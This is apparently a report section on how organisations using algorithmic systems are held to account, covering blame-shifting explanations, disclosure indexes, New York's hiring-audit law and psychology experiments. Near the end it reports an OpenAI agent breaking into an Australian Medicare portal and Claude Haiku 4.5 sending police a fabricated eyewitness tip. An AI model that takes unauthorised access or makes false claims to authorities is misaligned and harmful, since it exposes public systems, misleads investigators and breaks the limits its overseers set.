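The other is to move the blame onto the person the decision is about. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan had she paid off her credit card, the refusal may look like her fault, even though she did not choose the model or the threshold and may not have been able to pay. Designers also decide what an explanation includes, so they can draw attention away from their own part. The paper leaves the responsibility of the people who use such systems mainly to later research, but notes that they may end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, as the credit officer might.

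Courts can still hold a company liable regardless of whom the public blames, but the paper argues that laws far removed from public opinion may provoke a backlash and discourage people from using beneficial systems. This argument is only partly convincing because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, American law already holds makers of defective products strictly liable, however they explain their conduct.

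The evidence for the argument is also indirect. The studies it cites show that people blame AI systems for harm whether or not the systems explain themselves. The claim that explanations increase this blame comes from general theories of how people blame each other. An experiment could test this claim by showing people the same refusal with and without an explanation.

Withholding explanations would leave the applicant worse off, because she could not discover the repaid debt in her file. The paper accepts that responsible use requires explainable systems. It recommends models that people can understand directly, explanations that do not present the software as an agent, and laws that set each party's responsibilities in advance. The lender could follow the second recommendation by writing "We require a score of 0.62, and we chose a model that counts debts heavily" instead of "The system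 declined your application".

### A faithful reason that is a bad reason

Doshi-Velez and colleagues imagine a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program follows the same rule and rejects a patient's operation, with the explanation that it would have been approved if the moon had not been full. If someone changes the date to one without a full moon and reruns the program, it approves the operation. The stated reason is faithful, and a program whose explanations all passed this test would have a pivotal flip rate of 100%, but no competent doctor would accept the rule.

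The lender that deducts 0.05 from the score of everyone born abroad could just as honestly tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born in the country, and rerunning the model with her birthplace changed would confirm it. She can't change where she was born, so the explanation is useless as advice. But she could use it in court as evidence of discrimination, which she couldn't do if the lender had given a plausible reason such as her short time in the job.

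## Whether organisations are held to account in practice

A woman who can prove that a lender lowered her score because of her birthplace still needs a court or regulator to make the lender respond. In Bovens's terms, the lender is held to account if it explains its decision, someone questions the explanation, and consequences may follow. Researchers have mostly measured whether organisations have procedures for giving accounts, or whether they publish information. They know much less about how often anyone questions an organisation and what happens to it afterwards.

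### A checklist of eleven processes

Most catalogues of AI measurements rate models for qualities such as accuracy and bias. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023), Xia, Lu and colleagues set out to measure the accountability of a whole system, including the people who run it. They reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as official guidelines, and sorted the recommended practices into eleven process metrics.

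| Heading | Process metrics | What the lender might show |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Defined roles, a governance committee, a stated tolerance for risk, staff training, assessment of staff competence | A contract dividing the work with the vendor; training certificates |
| Auditability | Provenance of the data, provenance of the model, provenance and logging of the system, audits | Records of the 10,000 loans and the March update; audit reports |
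| Redressability | Incident reporting and response, built-in redundancy | A complaints form; a backup system |

Most of the metrics are answered yes or no. A lender with a governance committee can answer yes even if the committee has never discussed a refused loan. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may miss a great deal, and they had not yet tested the metrics on real organisations.

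Redress is the weakest part of the catalogue. Xia and colleagues define it as including compensation, but neither of its metrics measures whether anyone received it. One metric is built-in redundancy, which means having a spare component in case one fails. Their example is a Tesla system in which two chips must agree. This might stop a hardware fault from producing a wrong score, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the lender has already refused. The other metric requires a visible way to report problems and a process for investigating them, which a lender could have in place and still reject every complaint.

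The checklist is still useful to a lender setting up its procedures, because it might reveal, for instance, that nobody is responsible for checking the vendor's updates. But the lender could answer yes to all eleven items on the day it opened, before it had made a decision that anyone could question.

### An index of what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms base their products. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues assessed 13 companies against 100 indicators. These cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people obtain and use it. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

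The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. The fall is probably partly a real decline, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed some indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

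If the lender rented a model from a company with a high score, it could record more about the model's origins. But the points are for disclosure, so a company can earn them by clearly describing a practice that its critics consider harmful. In the 2023 edition, a company could earn the point for redress by disclosing any way for users to get redress for harm, even if it never compensated anyone.

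### New York City's law on hiring tools

Companies take part in such an index voluntarily, or researchers score them from what they have chosen to publish. New York City has made one kind of disclosure compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

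The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then compares each group with the one selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

Suppose the lender uses such a tool to shortlist people for jobs as credit officers, and it selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. In American discrimination cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the lender could publish 0.72 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate might cite the figure in court.

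For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study cannot establish whether the roughly 95% of employers that published nothing were breaking the law. An employer may have used no automated tool, used one that the law does not cover, or been covered and ignored the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that says its managers weigh the score equally with an interview can therefore decide that it has nothing to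 publish.

A job applicant can't tell these employers apart by looking at their websites. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit report does not indicate a violation. The sound verdict is "undecidable", as it is when an agent's log may be incomplete. The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such tools and, if it considers them exempt, why. A regulator could then investigate false declarations.

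Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with poor results may have used their discretion to avoid publishing them. Publishing a poor result would give evidence to an employer's opponents, while the fine for a violation is at most $1,500, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer with such a result has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, or to stop using it. The published ratios therefore cannot show how hiring tools in New York treat people on average.

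### Who checks the regulator

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how well it was doing so in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

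The low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers behaved, because to complain, a candidate would have had to know that a tool had scored her, recognise that the law covered it, and get her complaint past the helpline.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, though they faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Since the sample was the same, either the department had missed many cases or the two sets of reviewers read the law differently. Either way, an employer would struggle to know what to expect.

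Unlike the students' search, the Comptroller's audit examined an accountability relationship. Employers were supposed to answer to the department, which had to answer to the Comptroller for its enforcement. Metcalf and colleagues predicted that a regulator's scrutiny of companies would weaken unless someone outside the relationship could challenge it, and the audit is a good example of such a challenge. The Comptroller urged the department to improve its handling of complaints and its own checks. Such recommendations are a mild consequence, but they put the regulator's poor results on the public record.

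### What record-keeping does to an organisation

Outside New York, few laws make employers publish audits, but many organisations keep records they could use to give an account. *Accountability Capture* surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems at work. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Most participants had no more than five years' experience.

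| Finding | Share of the 100 participants |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Record-keeping has changed the organisation | 58% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records for legal or regulatory reasons | 31% |
| Employees have pushed back against record-keeping or evaded it | 23% |
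| The organisation has found problems in its records | 16% |
| Outsiders have queried or challenged its records | 11% |

Most organisations in the survey therefore had something to show a forum, but few participants knew of anyone outside who had asked about it. The 11% figure may be too low, since a junior developer might never hear of a letter from a regulator. It also includes queries from clients, and the survey did not follow up how the organisations replied or what happened to them. Even so, it is one of the few available figures on whether outsiders question organisations, and the gap between 87% and 11% is too large to be explained entirely by queries that participants didn't know about.

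Of the 58 participants who reported changes, 50 considered them positive. Some described better compliance or efficiency, and one said colleagues had become more careful in recording customers' orders. Others described colleagues as depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Nearly half of the organisations used records to monitor staff, so employees might resist record-keeping even if they had nothing to hide from a regulator.

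The paper's title adapts an idea from Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. An organisation decides which parts of an activity to record, makes people work in a way that produces those records, and adjusts the rules when people get round them. In "coffee badging", for example, employees who must attend the office swipe their cards, have a coffee and leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, so it also had to record when people left. A lender that required its credit officers to keep each file open for two minutes could face the same problem, because the log would soon show two minutes for every file whether or not the officers were reading.

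In the most serious account in the survey, a participant had seen people make "mass changes to information" so that it met their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. An auditor who saw only the current records would have found nothing wrong, but a log that kept every earlier version would have shown both sets of changes.

This is one person's description. The survey is evidence that people adjust records to satisfy an audit, but it did not count how many organisations had falsified them. Although 23 participants reported resistance, the question covered open objection as well as evasion, and some of their colleagues had found the software difficult.

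### When people expect to justify a decision

Employees' reactions depend partly on whether they feel accountable, which psychologists study separately from any formal duty. According to Hall and colleagues, whose work Kacianka and Pretschner summarise, people feel accountable when they expect that someone who can reward or punish them may evaluate what they did and ask for an explanation, even if no evaluation takes place. A credit officer may feel accountable to a manager who never checks the files, but not to an ombudsman who has power over the lender.

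Hall and colleagues describe four features of feeling accountable: whom people feel they must answer to, whether they must answer for their methods or their results, how important the task is, and how many things they must answer for. They suggest that important tasks make people more careful, and that answering for many things at once causes stress. An officer who must justify accuracy, speed and sales on every file may therefore behave differently from one who answers only for accuracy.

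Experiments have found that it matters a great deal when people learn they will have to justify a decision. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict were swayed by whatever they read first. This effect disappeared among people who were told before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, but remained among those told only afterwards. Expecting questions seems to have made people read the evidence more carefully, but it did not correct impressions they had already formed.

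*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) examined a task closer to the credit officer's job. Participants worked on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed to warn them or gave wrong advice. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes in both situations. A lender that wants its officers to catch bad scores should therefore tell them in advance that it will ask about accuracy, because officers who answer mainly for the number of files completed have little reason to question a score.

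Accountability can also make judgments worse. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from a useful fact, such as how many hours a student worked, and some irrelevant details. People who expected to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant details more weight because they were trying to take everything into account. A conscientious credit officer might similarly let a harmless remark count against a sound application.

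Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn of the duty before they form an opinion, and if the audience:

- has views that they do not know
- cares about accuracy
- is more interested in how they decide than in a particular outcome
- is reasonably well informed
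- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People tend to say what their audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend a decision if they learn only after making it that they must justify it. Many complaints procedures create both conditions. For example, an officer who knows that the manager likes officers to follow the model confirms a refusal, and first hears of the applicant's objection three weeks later. The officer will then probably look for reasons why the refusal was right.

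A lender could do better by telling officers each morning that a reviewer will ask them to explain a random selection of that day's files, without revealing what the reviewer thinks of the model. These experiments were short and participants knew researchers were watching them, so the size of any benefit in a real loan office is uncertain. They are still better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, because the researchers decided who had to justify their judgments.

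### Two accounts that came late

In 2026, two AI companies had to explain actions that their models had taken on government websites. In both cases, the public body affected did not know about the actions until the company told it.

An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had been assigned to research medical spending. Before the break-in, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files on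 the Medicare portal.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

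The other case began on 18 July, when Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to claim that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

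The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found it in the website's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
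|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Forum | Services Australia, then the Australian government | Philadelphia Police Department |
| Time from event to first notice | 83 days | 81 days |
| Account | An email describing the flaw and the agent's actions, with an offer of a briefing and evidence | A notice to the police, a meeting and a public report |
| Reported consequences | Criticism from the prime minister, a taskforce, a rapid review and more support for an AI safety law in 2027 | Criticism from the police; Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and began changing its training |

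The delays are almost equal even though one incident was a break-in and the other a false message. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and document the breach, and at least another 29 to report it. Better monitoring, with better logs and automatic alarms, might shorten the first delay. The second is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew enough to warn the agency that its portal had a flaw.

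Legal deadlines for reporting a problem often run from when a company becomes aware of it. The EU's data protection law generally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after they discover it. A similar rule for AI incidents would have addressed the last 29 days of OpenAI's delay but not the first 54, and a company that never checked its agents' logs might never face a deadline. A regulator would also need to set how quickly companies must look for problems.

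Even a good account can be much less useful if it comes late. If the refused applicant learned that the lender had used a repaid debt only on 25 May, 83 days after 3 March, the house she wanted might already have been sold. In Australia, the delay also kept the agency from fixing the flaw for almost three months, during which someone else might have exploited it.

Both public bodies could question the companies' accounts. Services Australia tested the vulnerability instead of relying on OpenAI's description. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and it offered supporting evidence, so the agency could check that claim. Rosenberg reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) that Philadelphia police officials met Anthropic's representatives. But the police had held a record of the false tip since July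 and had no reason to look at it, which shows that an independent record is of little use to a forum that does not know there is anything to check.

The criticism in both cases was partly about the account itself. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Bovens would count such embarrassment as a consequence, but it does not show that the government or the police could penalise a company for failing to report, as Lindberg requires.

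The Australian documents also show a second accountability relationship, in which the government was the actor and parliament the forum. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and a minister released it on 23 November. It showed that officials had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. The public therefore learned about the agency's unread email as well as OpenAI's delay.

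*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic explained that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Withholding names is reasonable for a software flaw, but outsiders could connect the report with Philadelphia only because the police spoke publicly. Anthropic says that it notified each government agency involved and that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but readers cannot check either statement from the report alone.

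It is also unclear whether anyone broke a rule in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden forms. A judge who checked only whether those instructions were followed might find no violation. Bovens's definition avoids this problem because Anthropic can owe the police an explanation for a badly written instruction as well as for a broken one.

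### Disclosure and accountability

These studies measure different parts of the relationship, and several of them do not measure the relationship at all.

| Source | What it measures | Does it cover questioning or consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics catalogue | Whether procedures exist | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies disclose | No |
| *Null Compliance* | Whether employers publish audits and notices | No |
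| *Accountability Capture* | Record-keeping and its effects on work | Questioning, in one answer |
| Experiments on felt accountability | How expecting to justify a judgment changes it | They create the expectation of questions |
| Comptroller's audit | How a regulator enforces a disclosure law | Yes |
| The two incidents | How particular accounts unfolded | Yes |

The two incidents come closest to showing accountability from beginning to end, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. Both are known because the companies reported them, so they don't show how often a company finds such an incident and doesn't report it.

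To estimate how often lenders are held to account, a regulator would have to start with lending decisions rather than disclosures. It could randomly select 500 people from credit bureaus' records of report requests, ask each whether a lender had refused them, and find out what happened to those who objected. The Comptroller's auditors did something similar on a small scale when they rechecked the 32 companies.
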